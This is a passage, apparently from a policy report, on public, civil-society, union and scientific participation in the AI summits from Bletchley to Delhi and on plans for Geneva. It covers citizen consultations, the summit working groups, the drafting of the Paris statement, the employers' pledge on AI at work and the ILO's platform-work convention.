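The participants in the French consultation were self-selected. People over 55 cast 53% of the votes but make up 42% of the population, while those aged 25 to 44 cast 18% and make up 29%. This younger group includes many of the people whose careers AI may change most. Men cast 50% of the votes, women 46% and non-binary people 4%. Statisticians could have corrected for age by giving younger people's votes more weight, but they could not have corrected so easily for interest in the subject. People who choose to vote on AI policy probably have stronger views on it than those who do not, and more participants of this kind would not correct for that.

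Participants in the French consultation also did not have to learn about AI or listen to anyone before voting. Members of the British panel changed their minds about some of their fears after four days with experts. Some of those who voted to ban AI in the French consultation might have done the same, while others might have become more convinced. The French vote records reactions to a sentence on a screen. This is still useful to a government, because it will have to defend its policies to people who have not spent four days studying them.

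The People's Panel avoided self-selection better, but not completely. People can refuse an invitation, and those who accept are likely to be more curious or have more free time. A panel also depends heavily on its organisers. The panel's call for a governing body with a place for citizens matched Connected by Data's aims. The members may well have reached that view themselves, but a sceptic would want to know which experts they met and how the organisers framed the choices.

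Global governance came first on the panel's list and had 85% agreement in the French vote. The two methods have quite different weaknesses, so the two results together are more convincing than either alone. They are evidence only of a broad preference, because the participants did not settle what powers a global body should have or what their own country should give up to create it.

### Delhi's open call and the plans for Geneva

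The Indian government ran an open call for comments on its online participation platform, MyGov, from 6 to 30 June 2025, nearly eight months before the Delhi summit. MyGov's *Help Shape the AI Impact Summit 2026* (2025) invited citizens, students, researchers and others to suggest ideas for the summit's themes and main deliverables. The page shows 645 submissions, including a lawyer's outline of a law with three levels of risk and a pitch for investment in an app that would combine chat with exam preparation. One contributor questioned whether children under 14 needed to learn about AI.

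India asked the public for ideas earlier than France had, when the programme was presumably easier to change, and anyone can read the submissions. But participants could not vote, and the page has no analysis of the submissions or replies to them, so the call was closer to a suggestion box than to the French consultation. It also had no equivalent of the People's Panel. Many of the ideas, such as AI in more languages and better access to healthcare, were already close to the government's plans, so their appearance at the summit would not show that the call had any effect.

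Switzerland has so far planned to consult organisations more than the general public. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) says that the "Road to Geneva" leading up to the summit will include consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. The page, from August 2026, does not mention a citizens' panel or a public vote. An earlier exercise by two Swiss organisations, the peace and technology foundation ICT4Peace and the AI network GenAI Zürich, combined an invitation-only round table with an open call. The call received 55 submissions, 52 with substantive answers, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*. Some respondents proposed ways for citizens to contribute to the summit. The organisers' *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) states that the exercise was not a representative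 survey.

In 2025 the Swiss technical university EPFL hosted a citizens' assembly on AI, whose members identified five major issues and urged politicians to act without delay. The assembly does not appear to have had any formal link to the summit.

A more ambitious plan would combine the size of the French consultation with the deliberation of the British panel. At the Paris summit, the French consultancy Missions Publiques and its partners launched a coalition to organise local citizens' assemblies and a global deliberative poll, in which a representative sample answers questions before and after discussing them. Missions Publiques' *A Coalition for Inclusive AI* sets a target of more than 10,000 people from over 100 countries and lists the French, Swiss and British governments as supporters. The participants would reflect their countries' populations by age, gender and education, according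 to Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democracy. The coalition's first experiment was the assembly of about 70 students at the ENS during the Paris summit, which was much smaller and less representative than the planned poll.

Connected by Data is also campaigning for a "Citizens' Track" that would connect public deliberations around the world to the Geneva summit and to the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In March 2026 it held an online workshop with the ISWE Foundation, which promotes citizens' assemblies, and the Swiss foreign ministry's democracy section. More than 50 people attended, and one speaker presented the French consultation as an example to learn from. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central to AI governance?* (2026) records participants' doubts. Some thought the word "citizen" could exclude migrants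 and refugees. Others warned that, without careful design, public engagement would reach only people who already had the interest, time and money to take part.

The organisers launched the track in Geneva in July (Connected by Data, 2026) and held a workshop at the UN's Palais des Nations to plan the next steps (Davies, 2026, *Citizens' Track on AI Governance*). Their report, Connected by Data's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, draws partly on lessons from climate negotiations. In the executive summary, which the Social Science Research Council republished, they ask the leaders of AI governance to create "docking points", places in the official process where officials would have to hear and consider the results of public deliberation. The People's Panel had no docking point at Bletchley. The French working groups came closer but had no published duty to reply. A Swiss docking point would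 need an official responsible for answering the results and a date early enough for negotiators to use them.

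## Steering committees and working groups inside the official process

The French government set up a steering committee and five working groups to prepare the Paris summit, and the Indian government set up seven working groups for Delhi. Both invited contributions from people outside government. These bodies worked much closer to the summit texts than any side event or public consultation.

The steering committees and working groups mainly prepared deliverables, such as funds, networks, charters and guidelines, that the host could announce at the summit. Governments negotiated the declaration separately. An outsider could therefore help design a new foundation but have no say in how governments welcomed it in the declaration.

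### The Paris committee and its five groups

Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy, led the preparations with five thematic envoys, who each ran a working group. According to the French government's press kit, the steering committee met five times and included representatives of some 40 countries and international institutions, along with academics, companies and civil society. More than 700 people took part in the working groups from summer 2024. The French foreign ministry instead reports some 30 countries and institutions on the committee and more than 800 people in the groups.

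It is unclear how much power the committee had. The press kit says its task was to give the groups "high-level guidelines". But in a November 2024 note to other EU governments, France wrote that Bouverot "regularly updates" the committee, which sounds more like a briefing than supervision. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* that the committee and the working groups "led the summit outcomes". However, Australia took part as a government, so it could also negotiate the text directly.

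Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include technology companies, charities and universities, was one of the committee's non-governmental members. Its representative wrote in *AI Action Summit: Where Do We Go From Here?* that the organisers had sought a broad range of advice, and that the final statement addressed most of what the organisation had asked for. But its requests, such as support for workers' skills and open research, were so close to the French programme that the match is little evidence that it influenced the statement. It more plausibly influenced a company pledge on AI at work, which it says drew on its guidelines.

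The organisers also held five meetings for civil society, which more than 500 organisations attended. If each meeting lasted two hours and about 100 organisations came, each would have had little more than a minute to speak.

The table matches the summit's results to the working groups by subject.

| Group | Envoy | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-interest AI | Martin Tisné | More than 200 people | Current AI, a foundation |
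| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | Almost 40 representatives of governments, unions, employers, academia and companies | A network of observatories on AI and jobs |
| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | More than 150 organisations, for its work on sustainability | The Coalition for Sustainable AI |
| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | More than 20 states, some 50 civil society organisations and around 30 companies | Work on cyber security and the manipulation of information |
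| Global governance | Henri Verdier | 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations | A map of AI governance, mostly unpublished |

Civil society made up nearly half of the trust group. It had its smallest share in the governance group, whose subject was closest to what governments negotiate, with only 10 of the 52 places. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* gives the governance group figure. It is by the group's co-chairs, Abhishek Singh, an official at India's IT ministry, and Verdier, who was France's ambassador for digital affairs.

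The most substantial result was Current AI, which started with $400 million for open datasets, smaller models and other public-interest projects. Nine governments backed it, and its "core partners" include Google and Salesforce, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the magazine that the challenge would be who sat on the board and how well they could keep it focused on non-profit projects.

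The host also decided which subjects to prioritise. In its November note, France named three possible main deliverables: a global platform to help countries build AI capacity, more sustainable AI, and clearer global governance. The trust group's work on safety and security was not among them. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025) records that Bouverot told French MPs on 5 February that the summit had a clear economic aim, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. Members of the groups could suggest projects that suited these priorities, but the organisers were not obliged to adopt projects that did not.

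### How a map dropped out of the Paris statement

The governance group met for seven months. Its members tried to agree on which aspects of AI need governing, then collected information on what international organisations and other initiatives were already doing. The co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, wrote the conclusions themselves. They acknowledged that the group had not properly debated whether to design a system of AI governance, but said the need for one seemed clear to them.

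The rapporteurs did not publish the group's review of existing initiatives because it relied on what organisations had said about their own work, and they felt they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to check it. They could have published it with a warning that it was unchecked, but they left it to the group's members, the international organisations concerned and the UN officials working on related plans.

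Governments negotiated the Paris statement through a different process. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, showed drafts to national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and invited written comments. It submitted a revised version on 4 February, according to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025). EU members finished voting on it two days later.

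The next day's version, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), still included a sentence about the group's work: "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance." That sentence was gone by 11 February. In the final text, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the signatories only take note of "efforts and discussions" in international forums. Negotiators had also added a footnote linking multistakeholder dialogue to the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on digital issues.

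Governments could still change the text after the EU vote, and one of their last changes removed the group's map. It is not clear who wanted it removed. The outside participants seem to have lost their place in the process between November, by which time the working groups had suggested deliverables, and mid-January, when officials were discussing a draft. The Council's account mentions comments only from national delegations. A member of the steering committee may have seen a draft informally, and any organisation could lobby its own ministry. But no published rule gave the ten civil society organisations in the governance group the right to see the wording or to learn why the map was removed.

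Some outside bodies appeared briefly on the statement. The Élysée's English version of 11 February lists eight after the countries and international organisations. They include the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had published the dissenting statement at Bletchley, the European consumer organisation BEUC, Hugging Face and Partnership on AI. The Élysée's French version of the same date, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), lists only countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The French version is probably later, because it omits the English list's duplicate entry for Estonia. It also leaves out the UN and the OECD, so the organisers may have decided to count only states and the two regional bodies as signatories.

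### Seven working groups for Delhi

India chaired all seven working groups for its summit, alongside international co-chairs, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. The Netherlands and Indonesia co-chaired the group on economic growth and social good. Its Indian chair was Debjani Ghosh, a fellow at the government think tank NITI Aayog who had previously led the software industry association Nasscom and Intel's South Asian business.

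Rajesh Aggarwal, the top civil servant in Maharashtra, was the Indian chair of the group on inclusion, according to AI Spectrum India's *India pushes inclusive AI ahead of Impact Summit 2026*. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the group on safe and trusted AI. None of these three chairs came from a rights group, a charity or a trade union.

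IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good Working Group*, the official page for Ghosh's group, lists one meeting, in Lucknow on 12 January 2026, five weeks before the summit. The public could submit ideas of up to 2,000 characters, or roughly 300 words, through a box on the page. The page also lists dozens of related events, from a round table of about 20 leaders in London to a coding workshop at a military medical college, but does not explain how their conclusions would reach the group. According to the Press Information Bureau (2025), the safe and trusted AI group held a closed meeting on 11 December, the same day as a full-day conference on its subject.

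Some organisations had better access. IT for Change, an Indian non-profit working on digital technology and social justice, took part in three consultations organised by working group chairs: on human capital, on democratising AI resources, and on resilience, innovation and efficiency. IT for Change does not report what it proposed or whether anyone replied. During the summit it held its own round table on AI governance with more than 40 organisations and experts, mostly from the Global Majority. They discussed which political, economic and ecological conditions should be non-negotiable for AI, a much more demanding subject than the voluntary guidelines the working groups were producing.

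India also set up expert engagement groups, including the two in which the Global Network Initiative worked on companies' multilingual commitments. These groups seem to have led to a result more directly than the ideas box did, though the result was a promise by companies and not part of the declaration.

### What the Delhi groups contributed to the declaration

The Delhi groups had a firmer link to the summit text than the Paris governance group did. The restricted draft that the Council of the EU circulated on 13 February 2026 has a section on each group's subject, and each section mentions at least one result.

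| Working group | Heading in the draft | Results mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Democratizing AI Resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Economic Growth and Social Good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses |
| Safe and trusted AI | Secure and Trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of technical tools, and a guidance note |
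| Science | Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Inclusion for social empowerment | Access for Social Empowerment | A platform for sharing knowledge |
| Human capital | Human Capital | Guiding principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Guiding principles and a playbook on infrastructure |

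However, governments only "take note of" or "recognize" these results. In diplomatic texts, such phrases let a government acknowledge a document without agreeing to follow it.

Two of the headings differ from the names of the groups, with "safe" changed to "secure" and "inclusion" to "access". There is no public explanation for the changes. The organisers may have wanted to keep the support of the United States, which had reportedly objected to references to diversity in Paris. In the podcast *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), Ravindran and his interviewer dispute the view that India moved away from safety. If they are right, the change to "secure" reflects diplomacy more than the group's work.

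The draft includes only some of what outsiders had asked for. Before the summit, the Global Network Initiative and its partner in Delhi collected views at meetings on four continents. Mago and Tewari's *Insights Document* summarised these views under several of the summit's own themes. On human capital, participants wanted fair pay and social protection for the gig workers who label data for AI systems. The draft's human capital section covers skills, education and training but not pay or working conditions. On democratising AI, participants wanted accountability for harms and better connectivity. The draft includes connectivity but not accountability. Connectivity was easy for the Indian government to accept because it fitted a summit about spreading AI more widely.

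### The participation paradox

Hickok and colleagues describe a participation paradox, in which outsiders can speak but not decide, and attribute it more to the process than to any one host. No summit has had a standard procedure for receiving outside contributions, combining them and passing them to decision-makers, so groups often have to engage at the last minute. They also note that the Paris working groups varied in their impact and had limited access to the main summit. They want future hosts to create "mingled tracks", where governments, companies and civil society deliberate together.

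Their description fits the declarations well but the deliverables less well, because outsiders in Paris worked on the plans for Current AI, and Partnership on AI says it influenced the company pledge. Even there, the host chose the themes and appointed the envoys, so outsiders mostly had influence within the host's agenda.

A month before the Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute wrote that the second day of the summits had "consistently been set aside" for closed talks between governments and industry, with very few people from civil society present. That description fits Bletchley better than the later summits, because the Seoul and Paris programmes both had places for some civil society guests on the second day, and Delhi's closed day was the fourth.

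AI Now's directors, writing from Paris as delegates to the summit, said in *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* that industry and governments were setting the terms of the AI race in private conversations outside the summit. If so, a seat on even an effective working group gives an organisation little say over investment in data centres or the loosening of regulation.

### The case for closed drafting

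Hosts have two good reasons to negotiate in private, speed and candour. EU officials discussed a draft of the Paris statement on 14 January, less than four weeks before the summit, and a two-week public consultation would have used up half that time. Governments that compete over AI can also try out a compromise more easily when their critics at home are not watching, and a minister who has publicly insisted on a phrase will find it hard to drop. India persuaded the United States, the UK and China to endorse the same text, which might have been harder if each objection had made the news.

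These reasons justify closed negotiations, but not keeping every draft secret. A host could publish its own first draft before other governments have taken positions on it, accept comments for a fixed period and then negotiate in private. Starting earlier would leave more time for this, and France could have done so because its working groups had been meeting since the summer. *From Delhi to Geneva*, by the Global Network Initiative and its partner, recommends that future hosts publish a timetable, the written submissions and summaries of how these affected the outcome. None of this would require a government to reveal its negotiating position.

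They also want working groups, steering committees or expert groups to have a role in drafting the outcome. Hosts are more likely to resist this, because it would bring outsiders into the negotiation. Publishing a first draft has risks too. A campaign over a single word could make that word a matter of national pride, and a government that wanted a weaker text would have more time to find allies.

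Restricted drafts sometimes leak. The German news service Table.Media put the Delhi draft online even though it was marked "LIMITE". Leaks mainly help organisations with contacts in ministries or the press, which tend to be the larger ones. If France had published a first draft that mentioned the governance group's map, everyone could have seen that negotiators later removed the reference, and the group's members could have asked why.

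## Trade unions and workers' demands

Trade unions have asked the summits for a say before AI is introduced and a share of the earnings from it, much the same things they wanted from employers when earlier machines arrived. They had no official place at Bletchley or Seoul, several in Paris, and apparently none in Delhi.

### What unions ask for

Unions want employers to consult them before introducing AI because the decision is hard to reverse afterwards. At the Paris counter-summit, according to VOA, Marie Vairon of the postal union SUD PTT gave the example of a scheduling tool at the French post office. Managers began testing it in 2020 and extended it to all staff in 2023, though Vairon called the results "not conclusive". Consultation lets a union ask for such results before a tool is extended. Collective bargaining goes further because a signed agreement binds both sides, whereas an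 employer who has only consulted can still carry on as planned.

A second demand is for limits on algorithmic management, in which software assigns tasks, sets pay, monitors performance or dismisses people. The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), the main global body of national union federations, wants people to keep oversight of decisions on jobs, wages and working conditions. The problem is most obvious among app-based drivers and couriers. Counterview's *Warning, not a victory* (2026) cites a Human Rights Watch finding that American platform workers earned a median of $5.12 an hour after expenses, about 30% below the federal minimum wage.

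Unions also want employers to pay for training, and want protection for the people who label data for AI systems or remove violent and sexual material from social media. Joan Kinyua and two colleagues founded the Data Labelers Association in Kenya after finding that the pay did not justify the work. The job came with no social security and often led to burnout and trauma, according to BehanBox's *Data work under Big Tech is a form of modern slavery* (2026). Many data workers are employed by subcontractors, so even if a union wins a dispute with the direct employer, a technology company abroad may still decide what the contract pays.

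### Bletchley and Seoul

The unions that signed the 2023 letter to Rishi Sunak included the ITUC, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the American federation AFL-CIO and two global federations, IndustriALL for manufacturing, mining and energy, and UNI Global Union for services. Together they represent tens of millions of workers, but none of them was invited to the Bletchley summit. Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, complained that unions had been "denied proper representation". Christy Hoffman, who leads UNI, called the exclusion "shameful" and said that workers needed to be included "from day one" in any plan to spread AI across the economy.

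Unions seem to have done little around the Seoul summit, and there is no obvious counterpart to the letter to Sunak. They had as little time to prepare as the organisers of side events, and may also have decided that a small meeting focused on frontier models was not worth the effort.

### Paris: at the ministry and in the theatre

France included unions in its working group on the future of work and gave them places at the summit. On 10 February 2025 Hoffman spoke on its main stage with the head of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, and the chief executives of Airbus and the staffing company Adecco. UNI Global Union's *UNI GS to AI Action Summit* (2025) described her as one of the few participants speaking directly for workers. She predicted that AI would displace many millions of people within five years, even on modest projections, and argued that "a voice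 on the job" reduces the fear and the risk.

Data workers also took part in the summit through African Tech Workers Rising, a project backed by UNI that was a featured presenter. Its representative, Sonia Kgomo, used to moderate content for Facebook. The project's members want better wages and safer jobs, and want large technology companies to answer for conditions at their subcontractors.

On the same day, the labour ministry held a conference across the city on AI and work. The programme, *L'IA & le monde du travail* (French Ministry of Labour, 2025), lists Eric Manzi, the ITUC's deputy general secretary, on a half-hour panel with the French labour minister, the head of the ILO and an employers' representative, plus video contributions from Brazil and the European Commission. A later 80-minute session for unions and employers had 14 speakers, including six from the ETUC and five French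 union confederations, which left an average of less than six minutes each.

No union official was listed for the three morning sessions, although these covered working conditions and algorithmic management. In the last session, Adecco and France Travail, the public employment service, presented their use of AI in recruitment. At the counter-summit that afternoon, Sandrine Larizza, who represents the CGT union at France Travail, said that generative AI was answering jobseekers' emails in place of staff, and that the service was using AI to cut staff numbers and make the remaining employees work faster.

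Unions took part in both the ministry event and the counter-summit that day partly because of how France organises labour relations. French law treats the five confederations at the ministry as nationally representative, a status that Solidaires and UNSA, whose members spoke at the counter-summit, do not have. The CGT has that status but appeared at both events, with an official from its section for engineers and managers at the ministry and Larizza at the counter-summit. Attending both can make sense, because national officials have to keep dealing with the minister, while a branch that objects to a particular system may get more from talking to a journalist.

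If the CGT had appeared only at the ministry, the labour minister, Astrid Panosyan-Bouvet, could also have presented its attendance as agreement. Having some members protesting nearby made that difficult. On 9 February she had urged companies and employees to embrace AI without delay, according to Brussels Signal's *French labour minister calls for speedy AI integration in business* (2025). The CGT accepted that AI could be useful but warned against using it as an excuse to cut jobs. Not everyone at the counter-summit rejected AI either. Stéphanie de Vanssay of UNSA's teachers' union said that students were using it "whether we like it or not" and that schools urgently needed to explain how and why to do so.

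Manzi's position was closer to de Vanssay's than to that of those who wanted to stop AI's spread. In a statement published by the ITUC, he called a future of work shaped by AI "inevitable" and said the open question was how to manage the change. The ITUC specifically asked for a binding ILO convention on platform work.

The same Monday, the ETUC, which represents 45 million workers, sent Emmanuel Macron an open letter about market power. The union group argued that any benefits of AI for workers "will be annulled" if a handful of companies monopolise the technology, as Pascale Davies reported in *Major trade union group calls on Macron and AI Summit* for Euronews. It asked governments to regulate AI at work, give unions better representation at future summits, and enforce competition law, including by breaking up the largest technology companies.

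Unions have good reason to be interested in competition policy, because a union can persuade a hospital to change its rota software only if the hospital can change it. Local bargaining achieves much less if the hospital depends on one of three suppliers and takes whatever that supplier sells. The letter's weakness was its date, four days after EU governments had finished voting on the Paris statement.

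### The pledge on AI at work

The most specific result for unions was an employers' pledge, the *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025). UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025) reported that more than 70 employers had signed it during the summit. The French Ministry of Labour published the text and set aside half an hour of its conference for statements in support.

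Its preamble draws on work by the OECD and the ILO, a G7 action plan, and a joint statement in which the G7's official union and business groups called for a fair distribution of AI's gains. Partnership on AI says it contributed guidelines on data work and on sharing prosperity. The ministry did not identify the drafters, so it is hard to tell how much of the wording came from the unions in the working group. The signatories committed to six objectives.

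| Objective | What the employers promised | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Social dialogue | To promote dialogue with workers' representatives on adopting, deploying and assessing AI, including through collective bargaining; to support unions' and employers' expertise | When talks must start, and whether they must end in agreement |
| Human capital | To foster investment in skills and support retraining, together with unions and employers' organisations | How much money or working time |
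| Safety, health, autonomy and dignity | To use AI to prevent injuries, address risks to mental health and involve "stakeholders" in monitoring and audits | Whether the stakeholders include a union |
| Non-discrimination | To ensure that AI "eliminates biases in recruitment" and does not exclude under-represented groups | How to test for bias |
| Privacy | To respect privacy and freedom of association when collecting data, and protect workers from misuse of surveillance | What counts as misuse |
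| Productivity and inclusion | To share AI's benefits, support digital skills and research, and promote labour standards along the supply chain | Who inspects the suppliers |

The first objective is the one unions wanted most, and the mention of collective bargaining is a real gain, since many companies prefer to talk about "engagement". But "promote" is a weak verb, because employers could claim to have promoted social dialogue after doing very little. For example, an insurer that wants software to score its call-centre staff could discuss the purchase with the union beforehand, negotiate limits on how managers use the scores, and review the results with the union after six months. It could make the same claim if it only held an information meeting a week before the launch.

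The training clause has a similar gap, because a company could meet it with either a generous retraining programme or a short online course. The separate promise to build up unions' own expertise is more unusual and could help a good deal, because workplace representatives need to understand a system to bargain over it effectively.

The most far-reaching clause, on supply chains, refers to a "requirement" that providers of AI systems respect global standards for everyone in the data supply chain, including living wages, safe workplaces and fundamental labour rights. If a bank signed the pledge and bought a chatbot from a developer whose contractor hires data labellers in Nairobi, keeping its promise would mean writing this condition into its contract with the developer, which would have to pass it on to the contractor. The bank would also need a way to find out what the labellers earn. The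 employers agreed on no wage level, no inspections and no way for labellers to complain.

### Who signed, and who has checked

The ministry's English text ends with the heading "List of first signatories" and a bracketed note that company logos go there. The French version, the French Ministry of Labour's *Engagement (pledge) en faveur d'une IA digne de confiance* (2025), has the same placeholder. Some companies have identified themselves. KPMG France's *Pour une IA digne de confiance dans le monde du travail* announces the firm's commitment alongside 29 signatories that belong to Impact AI, a French business network. It is unclear whether they were among the first 70 or joined later. No complete list seems to be public, which matters because a union representative cannot hold an employer to the pledge without knowing that the employer signed it.

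Companies agreed to monitor their own progress. An international working group was to propose a short list of indicators by September 2025, and companies' initial self-assessments could then be combined for the G7 summit in France in 2026. The closest thing to a set of indicators is a report for the Quebec research centre CIRANO by Hubert, De Marcellis-Warin and colleagues (2025). They compared the pledge with existing indicators for sustainability reporting and found some that fit, such as those on working conditions, training, and health and safety, but also critical gaps in measuring the risks and opportunities of AI systems. They proposed a Franco-Canadian forum to develop voluntary indicators.

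The programme for the labour ministry's anniversary conference on 11 February 2026, *L'IA & le monde du travail* (French Ministry of Labour, 2026), has no item on the pledge. Companies including Schneider Electric and the energy group EDF gave "testimonials" about responsible AI, and unions again had a joint session with employers. Officials and researchers from Germany, Britain, Italy, Brazil and France were due to report on a year's work by the network of observatories on AI and jobs, the summit's other main result on labour. The observatories had staff and a public body behind them, which the pledge seems to have lacked.

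The next day the French confederation Force Ouvrière issued a statement, asking in its title whether there would be action at last. *Sommet mondial sur l'IA en France* called for a national law and an EU directive on AI at work, and for support for workers along the whole AI supply chain. The G7's labour and employment ministers met in June. Their *Social G7 Communiqué* (2026) announced an online hub for AI training programmes but did not mention the pledge.

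There is no sign of published indicators, combined self-assessments or an independent check, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether the pledge changed anything. Some signatories may well have consulted their staff because of it. Hoffman had sensibly welcomed the voluntary pledge as a complement to regulation and "not a replacement". But the European Commission was planning to withdraw a proposed directive on liability for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit*, a resolution from the month after the summit, the ETUC objected to this plan and argued that without the directive, people harmed by an unfair dismissal or a biased hiring system would find it harder to get redress.

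### Delhi: a strike before the summit

Indian unions held a nationwide strike four days before the Delhi summit opened. They were protesting against new labour codes, not the summit, and said the codes undermined collective bargaining and the right to form unions. Nandita Haksar connected the two in Scroll's *Beyond the glitter of the AI summit* (2026), arguing that companies had pressed for freedom to hire and fire as a condition of adopting new technology. Her evidence for that link is thin, but the timing is significant because thousands of people marched over rights at work in the same month that the government hosted a summit with "human capital" among its seven themes.

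Gig workers also protested. On New Year's Eve 2025, between 100,000 and 300,000 of them switched off their apps from seven in the morning until midnight, according to Counterview. They wanted social security, assured wages and an end to punitive algorithms. In May 2026 the Gig and Platform Service Workers Union (GIPSWU) led a five-hour shutdown after a rise in fuel prices, and demonstrators demanded at least 20 rupees per kilometre. These demands went to platforms and the government. GIPSWU does not seem to have addressed any to the summit, perhaps because a declaration would do little for workers who needed higher pay immediately.

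No union appears to have had an official platform at Delhi comparable to Hoffman's in Paris. A union official could have sat on a panel, since there were hundreds of sessions and no complete list of speakers was published, but labour leaders had no equivalent of the chief executives' round table. Data workers contributed to the debate from outside the summit, through an interview with Kinyua that the AI Now Institute and its partners published beforehand.

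The official discussion of jobs was mostly about skills. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, told the summit not to expect "a massive negative impact" and predicted many new roles, as reported in People Matters' *AI Impact Summit* (2026). But participants in a session on the second day noted early signs of pressure on younger workers in jobs exposed to AI, according to NeGD's *Labour Market Resilience in Focus* (2026), an Indian government account. At the same session, Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said that retraining would not be enough without strong social protection, as quoted in New Kerala's *AI Era Demands Skills & Social Protection for Job Market Resilience* (2026).

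The main output on work was the Equitable AI Transition Playbook, which India developed with the ILO. *Mann ki Baat* (2026), a magazine from the Indian government's Central Bureau of Communication, describes the playbook as a roadmap for protecting workers' rights as industries adopt AI, which is a broader aim than retraining. The ILO's involvement does not mean that unions approved the playbook, because the agency's staff can advise a government without asking the ILO's members to approve the result.

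### The ILO, where unions vote

The ILO's annual conference gives unions a vote, which no AI summit has done. Under its "tripartite" model, each of the 187 member states sends four delegates: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Delegates vote individually, so workers' delegates can vote against their own governments. A new convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast.

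On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Conference adopted Convention 193 on platform work, which the ITUC had called for at the Paris summit. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*. At least 219 of the 406 votes in favour must have come from governments and employers, even if every member state's workers' delegate voted for the convention.

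The convention legally binds the countries that ratify it. It includes rules on transparency in automated systems and on access to a review of their decisions, and it protects platform workers whether or not national law treats them as employees, according to the ILO's *International Labour Conference ends with adoption of the first Convention* (2026). It also covers data work done through platforms, according to Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026). It may not cover content moderators employed by outsourcing companies, so it does not meet all the demands of Kgomo's colleagues.

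*Historic victory for platform workers*, from the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), traces the convention to more than eight years of union campaigning, so the Paris summit should not be credited with it. Those eight years are also the best argument against relying on the ILO for AI, since the systems in use when a campaign starts will be long gone by the time it ends. Ratification is also voluntary. According to Counterview, India and the United Kingdom, both former summit hosts, abstained in the vote, while the United States and New Zealand voted against.

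GIPSWU was not satisfied either. It said that "recognition is not justice" and objected that governments can exclude some categories of worker, that key safeguards depend on national law and that the convention guarantees no universal living wage. It still urged every country to ratify quickly. The convention changes nothing for a courier in Delhi until India ratifies it and passes a law. GIPSWU's criticism is a useful check on the global federations, which had campaigned for the convention and so had good reason to call it a victory.

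In April 2026, at IndustriALL's initiative, the ILO also held a week of talks between governments, employers and unions on AI in manufacturing. The three groups agreed that employers must inform, involve and consult workers in good time when introducing AI systems likely to affect them, according to IndustriALL's *ILO puts decent work at the centre of AI in manufacturing* (2026). The conclusions are not binding, but they are harder to dismiss than a union's own demands because employers' representatives helped to negotiate them.

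At the June conference, the workers' group also secured a commitment to an expert meeting on AI and social dialogue. IndustriALL's *Workers' rights advance at 2026 International Labour Conference* (2026) says employers tried to confine the question of gender bias in AI to the talks on platform work, but workers' delegates kept it in a separate text on equality. This is one side's account, but it identifies the disputed wording, who opposed it and what happened. Outsiders at the AI summits can rarely give that much detail about wording they wanted.

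Unions have directed their recent statements mainly at bodies where they have a recognised role. In December 2025 the G7's union group, Labour 7, urged ministers to follow up seriously on their earlier commitments. In 2026 the ETUC told EU policymakers in *Europe must shape AI before it reshapes Europe's jobs* that the spread of AI was too important to leave solely to chief executives. Unions do not yet seem to have addressed a comparable statement to the Geneva summit or the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

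The tripartite model also leaves some unions outside. Each country has only one voting workers' delegate, and large established federations are best placed to fill the seat. IT for Change's *113th Session of the International Labour Conference 2025* (2025) lists a three-day event that GIPSWU helped to organise elsewhere in Geneva during the conference, much as campaigners do at AI summits. Governments can also abuse the arrangement. At the 2026 conference, delegates questioned the legitimacy of the official delegation from Belarus, where dozens of union leaders are in prison.

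An AI summit could copy only part of the ILO's model. Unions and employers have an obvious claim to negotiate rules on work, but a much weaker one on biological weapons or facial recognition, and rights groups would have no vote. Switzerland could let the ILO's workers' and employers' groups choose their own representatives for the summit in Geneva, where the ILO has its headquarters. It could also show them the draft passages on jobs while governments can still change the text.

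## Scientists' statements, reports and conferences timed to the summits

Academics have contributed to the summits through a commissioned report and through their own initiatives. Governments commissioned the report at Bletchley, and an edition has come out before every summit since. Scientists have also published papers, held private dialogues and organised their own conferences, often close to a summit. Governments have some reason to read the commissioned report because they helped to create it, but it is not allowed to recommend policies. Scientists can make any demands in their own statements, but no government has to respond.

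### The report that governments commissioned

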